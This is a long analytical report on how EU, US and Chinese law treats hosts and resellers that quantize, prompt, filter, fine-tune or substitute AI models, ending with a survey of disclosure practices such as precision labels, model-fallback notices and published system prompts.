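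Adding prompts and filters may instead make the host the provider of an AI system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes products that wrap a model in extra functions, guardrails and adjustments to its output. If such a product can serve many purposes, it is a general-purpose AI system. A host that adds its own instructions and a medical filter arguably sells such a system, even if customers reach it only through a programming interface. But Schnurr uses the term "intermediary input suppliers", which suggests a lesser role, for cloud companies that host models and offer tools to augment the answers. The Act does not specify how many additions turn access to a model into a system.

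The consequences would be modest at first, because the provider of an ordinary AI system has few duties under the Act. Schnurr notes, however, that the provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A host that knew its 4-bit copy gave dangerous drug advice would therefore have to inform them, even if its system was not classed as high-risk.

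### What a modifier has to document

If a host crossed the threshold, its duties would cover only what it had changed. It would have to add a description of the modification and the new training data to the existing technical documentation. Its copyright policy and summary of training content would have to cover only the new data. A host based outside the EU would normally also have to appoint a representative there.

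The limit makes sense because a host knows what it added but can't know how the developer gathered and filtered the original 15 trillion tokens, which the developer already has to document. Without the limit, both companies would have to document the same training, and the host would have to guess how it was done.

The rule is stricter for models with systemic risk. A company that significantly changes one must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of the resulting model. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect those risks.

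Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write the documentation that authorities and downstream companies would otherwise receive. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and basic technical information must be public. These developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A host that crossed the threshold, kept its altered weights private and charged for access could not claim the exemption. The Commission treats paid access as monetisation if the provider's own platform is the only place to get the model.

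### Is the threshold too high?

The Commission wants most fine-tuning to stay outside the rules, so that small companies can build on existing models without doing a developer's paperwork. A compute threshold suits this purpose because a company can estimate its compute with one multiplication. Under a test based on behaviour, every modifier would have to run an agreed set of evaluations to find out whether the rules applied, and no such set exists. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original compute also treats models of different sizes alike, because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute, but the threshold is also higher. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and says it may change its approach as companies spend more on modifying models.

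The objection is that compute measures the work put into a change rather than its effect on the model. Kimi K2's faulty template and some of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies changed behaviour sharply with little or no training compute. Even in fine-tuning, the content of the training text can matter more than the amount.

The Act's rules for model providers apply one compute threshold to two kinds of duty, and each side is right about one of them. Copyright policies and training summaries concern data, so it is reasonable to require them only of companies that have used a lot of it. Telling a customer that a model now runs at 4 bits takes the host almost no effort, and the customer needs to know this however much compute was involved.

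### High-risk systems under Article 25

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, education or law enforcement. Others, such as some medical devices, are regulated products, or safety components of them, that an outside body must assess before sale. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, document them, arrange human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

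Whether the clinic assistant is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the firm's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An assistant sold for checking drug doses may well be a medical device that needs outside assessment, while one sold for drafting appointment letters probably is not.

According to the amended text, available on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

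- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although contracts may allocate the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A reseller that sold the firm's finished assistant as its own product would meet the first condition. The host does not, because it sells access to a model and has not put its name on the assistant.

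A company can change an AI system's purpose without making any technical change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose system and becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the tool's purpose. A host could similarly take on the duties of such a provider by advertising its general chat service for diagnosing patients, without changing the model's weights.

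Saying nothing about purpose may not protect the host either. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft interprets the test for regulated products broadly. Intermediaries therefore have a strong incentive to write "not for medical use" into their terms, and the clinic-software firm should check for such a clause before signing.

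### Substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that is made after a system goes on the market and that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. The definition has no compute threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a similar definition.

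The definition could cover all four of the host's changes. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including fine-tuning, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and reconfigured filters. Quantization is not on the list, but it can reduce accuracy, which the law requires of high-risk systems.

Much depends on when the host changed the model. If it did so before the firm assessed the assistant, the firm unknowingly assessed the altered model, and nothing has changed since. If the host switched from 16 bits to 4 a month after the assistant went on sale, the assistant no longer matches its assessment.

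It is less clear who has made the modification in that case. Article 25 applies to any third party, and the host did change how the assistant behaves. But the host changed a model that it serves to many customers, and it may never have heard of the assistant. Schnurr raises a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the model underneath a recruitment system, and does not resolve it. The narrower reading, which excludes the host, seems more practical, since a company can hardly carry out a conformity assessment of a product it does not know exists. However, that reading leaves the firm responsible for a change that it did not make and may not have noticed.

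In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first system's risk scores. The first vendor then improves its model in an update. Because the update was planned, it is probably not a substantial modification, but it may still make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second system.

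A change that the firm foresaw and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification. The firm could therefore reduce its exposure by testing the assistant at both 16 and 4 bits and including both in its initial assessment, but it could not do the same for a secret prompt.

Schnurr does not want the definition to cover every change, because developers update AI systems constantly and a very broad reading would discourage improvements. Schnurr suggests that routine updates should normally be excluded, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small ones have added up to a substantial modification. This would suit hosts that adjust their service every few weeks, but the check would require a record of the adjustments.

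When another company becomes the provider of a system under Article 25, the original provider loses that role but must help the new provider. Under the amended Article 25, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

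Schnurr finds no direct duty on the company making the change to tell the original provider about it. The original provider may therefore have a duty to help a company it has never heard of with a change it does not know about.

### Information the firm can demand

Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of a general-purpose model must supply documentation to companies that want to build the model into their systems. The documentation must describe, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, technical requirements and training data. The provider must offer it without waiting for a request and keep it up to date.

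The clinic-software firm might get no documentation, since the developer of an open-weight model may be exempt. Even a diligent developer would describe only its own model. Under the Commission's guidelines, changes made by the developer or on its behalf count as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer must update its documentation to reflect them. If an authorised cloud company quantized a model on the developer's instructions, that change would probably belong in the developer's documentation. The clinic's host made its changes on its own behalf, so the developer has no reason to record them, and the host has no duty under this article because it is not a model provider.

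Article 25(4) is more promising because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

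If the assistant is high-risk, the firm can use this provision to ask for details of precision, prompts, filters and fine-tuning. Schnurr suggests that suppliers might disclose how their component's performance varies over time and what could make it worse, give notice of relevant updates, and provide access to logs. Schnurr distinguishes between information a customer requests and information the supplier volunteers. Notice of a change belongs in the second group because the firm can't ask about a change it doesn't know about.

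The firm has a contract with the aggregator but not with the host. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires a separate agreement between the firm and every supplier, including any it may be unable to identify. Schnurr considers this unworkable in long supply chains and recommends passing information through existing contracts. The aggregator would then owe the firm the information and have to obtain it from the host.

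Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that knew of and accepted such a use could not rely on that exclusion. These limits are meant to keep rules for high-risk products from applying to every digital service that an AI system calls. Without them, a search engine could have to give compliance documents to a medical company whose software had used it to look something up.

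The proposal has a weakness in the clinic's case, because the host has no direct contract with the firm and so would owe it nothing under Article 25(4). The firm would depend on the aggregator's contract with the host, and Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely does not address such contracts. If the aggregator had never asked its hosts about prompts or fine-tuning, it would have no information about them to give the firm.

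Both of Schnurr's papers come from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models and would benefit from a narrow duty. CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the contents. The practical problem of identifying distant suppliers is real regardless of who raises it.

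### What users must be told

Article 50 of the AI Act protects people who use AI systems or see their output. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

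Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* notes that these duties apply to systems rather than models, so they cover companies that build products on somebody else's model. The clinic-software firm must ensure that nurses know the assistant is AI and that its answers carry the required mark. The firm would still be responsible for the mark if the host's filter rewrote an answer and damaged it. The host would have its own duties under Article 50 only if its service counted as a system, and it would have to notify people only if that system dealt with them directly.

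These duties do not require anyone to tell the nurse which model wrote the answer, at what precision it ran or what instructions the host had added. A service could conceal all four changes and still comply with Article 50.

### Dates and missing guidance

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but left the duties of model providers in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page give the following dates:

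| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | In force since August 2, 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Providers of older general-purpose models | August 2, 2027 |
| Most Article 50 duties | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 | In force since December 2, 2026 |
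| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark AI-generated content as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

If the clinic assistant is a medical device, the firm therefore can't use Article 25 to get information until August 2028, and will have to negotiate for it until then. Mayer Brown adds that the high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A change might therefore bring an older assistant under the rules, but it is unclear whether a change by the host would count.

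The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). These two sets matter most to intermediaries, but in July 2026 the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* still listed them as planned. The Commission has finished its guidelines on general-purpose models and on Article 50. It may also recommend voluntary contract terms for high-risk providers and their suppliers. Technical standards are late too. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management.

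## Which duties American and Chinese law attach to a change

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. A host's duties there come from several state laws, each aimed at a different problem, and from the federal ban on deceptive business practices. California's laws cover altered models most extensively. China makes many public AI services display the name of the model they run on, which neither the EU's AI Act nor the American laws below generally require.

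### Training data in California

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data. Some hosts count as developers, because the law defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for the public (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). A substantial modification is any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, and the law expressly includes fine-tuning.

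This definition has no compute threshold. The clinic's host fell far short of the European Commission's one-third threshold, but it is probably a developer in California if its fine-tuning materially changed the answers. It would then have to post the documentation on its own website before offering the altered model to Californians, even if it charged nothing.

The law lists twelve items to include, such as the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic text. If the host had trained on patient records or its customers' conversations, readers should find at least a hint of this in the entry on personal information.

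Many changes can trigger the law, but it requires little disclosure about most of them. An added prompt, a filter or a 4-bit copy could each materially change a service's performance, so any of them might make the host a developer. The host would still have to describe only its data, and would not have to disclose the prompt's wording or the model's precision. Because the law counts testing as part of training, a host that tested its 4-bit copy on a set of medical questions might have to list the questions but would not have to say that the copy was 4-bit.

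The law also leaves unclear how far back a host's documentation must go. It requires documentation of the data that "the developer" used, which suggests only the host's billion tokens. But it also requires a summary of the datasets used to develop the system, which could include the original 15 trillion. The narrower reading is more practical and would match the EU's rule that a modifier documents only its own changes.

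Members of a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so a company that sold an assistant only to hospital doctors could probably avoid the law. The clinic-software firm has a weaker claim to this exception, because a clinic is not a hospital and "medical staff" may not include nurses. The host can't use the exception if it sells access to anyone who pays.

AB 2013 is weak on enforcement. Conventus Law notes that it contains no compliance mechanism and does not define the "high-level" summary it requires. Public officials might instead sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. Nobody has to tell customers that the documentation exists, so the firm would have to look for it on the host's website. Even so, of the American laws discussed here, AB 2013 is the most likely to reveal that the host has fine-tuned the model.

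### Marks on images, audio and video

The California AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 in 2024, and AB 853 extended it in 2025. It took effect on August 2, 2026. The legislature then rewrote much of it in SB 1000, which has applied since September 30, 2026, so many older summaries of the Act are out of date.

The Act requires a "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio. This is a mark that software can read but people do not normally notice. Under the text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), the mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool for reading its marks. These requirements do not apply to text, so the clinic assistant is unaffected unless the firm adds a feature such as spoken answers.

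Before September, the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed that threshold. The Act now binds anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. A small company that only runs downloaded weights could still argue that it has not produced a system, but that is harder to argue if it has fine-tuned the model and added its own filters.

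For an image service that counts as a provider, the Act comes close to banning undisclosed substitution. The mark must name the system that made the image, so a service that advertised one model and used another would have to put the real name in every file. The "version information" requirement is less clear. For example, a 4-bit copy of an image model might or might not count as a separate version.

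The Act also deals with licensees that disable the marks. Under the original rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider that learned of this had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. SB 1000 gives the licensee a chance to repair the system:

1. When it grants a licence, the provider tells the licensee about its duties under the Act.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
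3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others, and to report to the provider which it has done.
4. If the licensee does not report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell California's attorney general.

Up to seven days can therefore pass between the provider's discovery and the licensee's deadline. The trigger is the loss of compliance, whatever the cause, so fine-tuning that damaged a watermark would count, as would a filter that stripped the mark from finished files.

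SB 1000 expressly exempts providers from monitoring their licensees. This protects developers of open-weight models, who often can't tell who has downloaded their work, but a developer who never checks may never have to act. Ending a licence may achieve little once a host has its own copy of the weights, so the licensee's duty to stop also covers copies and modified versions.

From January 1, 2027, a "GenAI hosting platform" must also not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). The term means a website or app that offers source code or model weights for download, and the law firm O'Melveny reads it the same way. The clinic's host is not a hosting platform under this definition, because it sells answers and keeps its altered weights. A public model library is one, and would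 have to remove an image model if it knew that somebody had disabled the marking. AB 853 set the civil penalty for breaking the Act at $5,000 per violation, and counts each day of a provider's violation separately.

On the same day as SB 1000, California adopted other measures, including a ban on deleting digital watermarks and a requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). If that requirement covers the clinic assistant, the firm has another reason to ask about the host's prompt, because a system prompt can make some models describe demographic groups in a more biased way.

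### Laws for the most advanced models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. All three apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, also pay for independent audits.

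| Law | In force | Time allowed for reporting a serious safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The reporting times come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, developers send the reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law. They must also tell law enforcement or a public safety authority about an imminent danger. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

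These three laws do not cover the clinic's model, because its training used about one-sixteenth of the threshold compute, even including the host's fine-tuning. The developer, the host and the firm therefore have no duties under them for this model.

A company that hosts a larger model would probably have no duties under these laws either. California's law covers those who have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition, a person who "has trained" one (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Running a frontier model, compressing it or placing a prompt in front of it is not training. The RAISE Act applies to models "deployed, or operating" in New York, but its duties still fall on developers.

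Fine-tuning is harder to classify. California adds the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. New York also counts the compute used for original training, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI. Suppose a host fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A regulator could say that the host has trained a model whose total is above the threshold, and that any other reading would let a company remove a frontier model's refusals without taking on any duties. The host could answer that the count covers only modifications by the original developer, and that its own fine-tuning used a trivial amount of compute.

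The host has the better argument about ordinary fine-tuning. The laws target the few companies that can pay for enormous training runs, and nothing suggests that legislators wanted safety reports from everyone who teaches a model medical vocabulary. The wider reading would be much more tempting if a host had deliberately removed safety training.

A customer would learn little even if the wider reading prevailed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says Illinois requires a transparency report before a new or substantially modified frontier model is released. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the report's contents, which include the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. A host could supply all of these without disclosing the model's numerical precision or its own prompt.

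### Decisions about people in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

Colorado's AI law covers tools that process personal data and materially influence "consequential decisions" about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists health care, employment, housing and insurance among the areas covered. An assistant that ranked patients for treatment could easily fall under the law, but one that answered a nurse's general question about a drug, without any patient's details, probably would not.

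The firm is clearly the developer of such a tool, and the clinics deploy it. The host is less likely to be covered because it sells a general service and has no part in the decision. A host that marketed its altered model for ranking patients would have a much weaker argument that it isn't covered.

The host's changes can still cause problems for the firm. Developers have duties concerning a tool's intended uses, limitations and risks, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that they must keep compliance records for three years. If the host reduces the model's precision to 4 bits and the assistant starts missing certain symptoms, the firm's account of its limitations may become wrong without the firm knowing. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New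 Framework*.

### Selling one model under another's name

The most useful American rule for victims of substitution is much older than AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in most kinds of business, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception sets out three elements:

1. The seller made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead customers.
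2. The customers' interpretation was reasonable in the circumstances. If the seller was addressing specialists, the test is how a reasonable specialist would have understood it.
3. The matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, so even a routing mistake could break the law if the seller advertised one model and delivered another.

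Substitution fits the three elements well. A model's name on a price list is an express claim, a software developer would reasonably take it literally, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The Supreme Court considered a similar practice in *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), where mills had sold a species of yellow pine as "California white pine". The Court held that buyers were entitled to the wood they had ordered, even if they could not have explained their preference. By the same logic, a reseller could not defend itself by showing that its substitute was just as good. This could matter because some of the suspected substitutes in the study of shadow APIs were larger or newer than the models advertised.

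Cases in which a host sells the model it names but doesn't disclose changes to it are harder. The FTC treats half-truths, in which silence makes a seller's other statements misleading, as deceptive. It generally does not treat pure silence about a subject the seller has never raised as deceptive. A host that quotes the developer's 16-bit test scores while selling a 4-bit copy has arguably told a half-truth, as has one that promises "unmodified" access and adds a prompt. A host that gives only the model's name has a better defence.

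That defence depends on what customers think a model's name means. The host could say that the industry uses one name for copies at many precisions, and that 8-bit copies perform almost identically. The FTC could reply that customers choose a model for its published results and expect roughly those results. That argument is strong for a 4-bit copy that refuses far fewer harmful requests, and even stronger for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning is meant to change the answers. For an 8-bit copy with no measurable loss, the host should win.

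Aggregators also face legal risk. The FTC expects a seller to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it. An aggregator that repeats a host's description without checking it may lack that basis, particularly after customers have complained.

The FTC has already acted against companies that misdescribed their AI. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming to have trained its system on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and the FTC said the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC said the company had never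 tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer.

None of these cases involved a seller that passed off one language model as another. IntelliVision and Workado are the closest, because both concerned false statements about how a company had trained the model in its product. The legal argument against such substitution therefore rests on general principles and on cases about other goods.

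Finding and punishing the seller may be harder than winning that argument. Many shadow APIs have anonymous operators, who may be outside the United States. If the FTC can identify the company, it can demand internal records, which would settle questions that testing the API's answers can't. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so a reseller might face only an order to stop.

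### Naming the model in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including services sold through a programming interface. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A filing for a model typically includes a safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

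A company that builds on someone else's filed model can use a simpler procedure. In a January 2025 notice, the CAC said applications that directly call a filed model, through an API or otherwise, can register with the local regulator. By the end of 2024, regulators had accepted 302 filings and 105 of these registrations.

The same notice requires public services to display the name of the model they use, with its filing number or the number given to a registered application. They must show this information in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Suppose a travel company adds a chatbot to its app and runs it on a filed DeepSeek model. The company registers the chatbot and displays DeepSeek's model name with the relevant number, which a user can look up in the regulator's published lists.

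This is a working example of a duty to name a supplier, and it puts little burden on the company. But it identifies only the model's supplier. If the travel company bought access through an aggregator and a host, neither would have to appear on the page. The display also omits numerical precision, prompts and filters, so a heavily altered copy could carry the same name as the original.

The simpler procedure is for companies that call a filed model "directly", and a host that has fine-tuned the model can't easily claim to do that. It will probably need its own filing, which would give the altered model its own entry in the register. Adding a prompt seems compatible with a direct call. It is less certain whether running a 4-bit copy on the host's own computers counts as one.

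Little is known about compliance. The lists show how many services have completed the process, but not how many apps display the correct model name or whether that model generates their answers. In 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped filing or registration, but the total does not show how many products had a missing or false model name. Undocumented resellers of foreign models are the least likely to comply, because they probably have no valid number to display.

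Separate Chinese labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI-generated files to carry hidden marks in their data that include the service provider's name or code. These marks can help trace a file to the company that offered the service, but they do not have to identify the model used.

If the clinic-software firm sold its assistant in China for use only by clinic staff, it could argue that it was not serving the public and that the Interim Measures did not apply. That argument would be much harder to make for a version used by patients. The table assumes a patient version for China and the original text assistant for the United States.

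| Law | 4-bit weights | Added prompt | Medical filter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Covered if performance changes materially, but only data need be disclosed | Same as for 4-bit weights | Same as for 4-bit weights | Host probably has to publish a summary of its training data |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942, AB 853, SB 1000) | No duty, because the assistant produces only text | No duty | No duty | No duty |
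| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No duty, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations | No duty | No duty | No duty, even after adding the host's compute |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No clear duty on the host; the firm's account of the tool's limits may become wrong if the law covers the assistant | Same as for 4-bit weights | Same as for 4-bit weights | Same as for 4-bit weights |
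| Federal ban on deception | Deceptive if the host claims 16 bits or relies on 16-bit test scores | Deceptive if the host promises unmodified access | Deceptive if the host promises unfiltered answers | Strong case if the host sells the result as the original model |
| China's filing and naming rules | Model's name and number required, but not its precision | Name and number required, but not the prompt | Name and number required, but not the filter | Host probably needs its own filing |

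## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

No current law clearly requires the clinic's host to tell its customers what it has changed, although California may require a summary of its training text. The host therefore mostly decides for itself what to disclose, unless its customers negotiate for more.

### What each reader needs

A fact is worth disclosing to people who can act on it. A nurse who knows that a filter blocked an answer can look up the dose elsewhere, but has no use for the name of a quantization method. The clinic-software firm can use that name to choose another host. An auditor can examine material that the host would never publish.

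| Fact | Who needs it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | Business customer | To find the developer's test results and know when to repeat its own tests |
| Host | Business customer, regulator | To know which company can read the text and whom to question |
| Precision and quantization method | Business customer | To judge the risk, since two 4-bit methods can affect refusals differently |
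| Generation settings and chat template | Business customer | To reproduce an answer and detect a hidden length limit |
| System prompt | End user, business customer, auditor | Users need to know what it steers, customers whether it conflicts with their own instructions, and auditors the full text |
| Filters | End user, business customer, auditor | Users need to know when one has acted, customers which topics it covers, and auditors how often it is wrong |
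| Fine-tuning | Business customer, regulator | Customers need its purpose and amount, and regulators may need to check the text for personal data |
| Fallback models | End user, business customer | To know which model answered and what triggers a switch |
| Evaluations rerun after the change | Business customer, auditor | To see the combined effect of all the changes |
| Date of each change | All of them | To match a bad answer to the version that produced it |

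The evaluations are probably the most useful item for the firm, because if it knows only that the weights are 4-bit, it has to guess how much the answers have changed. The developer's published scores cover only the original model, so the host should run its own tests. It should test the finished service, because rounding a fine-tuned model and then filtering its answers may have effects that separate tests would miss.

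### Four forms of disclosure

A public page is cheap to publish, and anyone can read it, including researchers and journalists who aren't customers. But it describes the service in general, so a firm using the service can't learn from it what happened to a particular request. It also goes out of date if nobody updates it.

A field in each response links the disclosed facts to that answer, which matters when a different host or model may answer the next question. Nurses never see the raw response, so the firm's software has to turn the field into a notice on the screen. Any intermediary can also delete or rewrite the field, just as it can edit the answer.

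Advance notice lets a customer act before a change reaches its users. The right period depends on how long the customer's tests take. Two weeks seems reasonable for a customer that needs to run a few hundred prompts to detect a shift in refusals and have a clinician read the doubtful answers. Urgent repairs, such as fixing a broken template, can't wait that long, so the host would need to make them at once and announce them the same day. Customers would also start to ignore notices if they received too many, so the host could reserve notices for changes to the model, weights, precision, prompt or filters, and record smaller adjustments on its public page.

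A host can give an auditor confidential access to the full prompt, the filter rules and the training text without revealing them to competitors. But customers then have to trust an auditor whom the host probably pays, and the findings apply only to the version the auditor examined.

These forms of disclosure work best together. The clinic's host could describe its normal service on a page, report filter actions in each response, announce changes two weeks ahead and show an auditor the rest.

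### How OpenRouter labels hosts and precision

OpenRouter relies on hosts to declare the precision at which they run models. Its *For providers* lists eleven accepted number formats, such as "int4" and "bf16", and tells hosts to leave the field empty if the precision is undeclared. The labels don't specify the quantization method.

OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes default routing that weighs price, speed, reliability and well-formed tool calls, while the company's *Models & Routing* describes a price-based rule. The default in *Provider Routing* covers all available hosts and does not factor in precision, so a customer who doesn't filter hosts by precision could get one answer from a 16-bit copy of a model and the next from a 4-bit copy.

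OpenRouter is stricter about service tiers, which are faster or slower grades of the same model at different prices. If a host uses one model identifier for several tiers, each response must include the name of the tier that served the request. OpenRouter hides the tier from customers until a test request returns the right name, because otherwise it couldn't detect a downgrade. It could also require hosts to report precision in each response, which would prevent them from leaving the field empty but not from lying.

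Customers can also ask for a record of what the aggregator itself did. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an optional field that lists the hosts considered, the one chosen, any failed attempts, and any filters or compression that affected the request. In its example, compression cut a conversation from 42 messages to 30. A clinic would want to know that, because a missing message might have mentioned an allergy.

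The record covers OpenRouter's own processing, so it wouldn't reveal the host's prompt or fine-tuning. It is off by default and absent from cached answers. OpenRouter also warns that fields may change meaning or disappear without notice, so the record is a poor basis for a permanent log.

### How Anthropic reports a switch of model

Anthropic's Fable models run automated safety checks on every request and can pass blocked ones to a less capable Opus model. The checks cover offensive cybersecurity, some AI development and much of biology, including toxicology and drug design, so a clinic assistant built on Fable might trigger a switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users of its apps see a notice when this happens, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If they turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses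 the conversation instead.

Companies that use the programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, and can easily misreport it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker at the point of any switch and a usage record for each model tried. After a switch, later questions in the conversation can go straight to the fallback model, and those answers carry no marker. An application that checked only for markers would notify a nurse of the first substituted answer but not the rest. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record for every response.

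When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the automatic version of this feature did not work through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Customers on those platforms had to handle the fallback in their own software, so what a user learned about a switch depended on how well the customer had written that software.

### Which companies publish system prompts

Anthropic has published system prompts for its chat apps since August 2024, when ITPro reported the first release, but the record is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The prompts do not apply to customers of its API.

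Even a partial record can reveal changes that matter. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared two published versions and found a new rule that if a user shows signs of an eating disorder, the model should give no specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. The rule is sensible for the general public, but a dietitian testing the app would want to know about it. Willison also noted that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of the model's tools, which affect what it can do.

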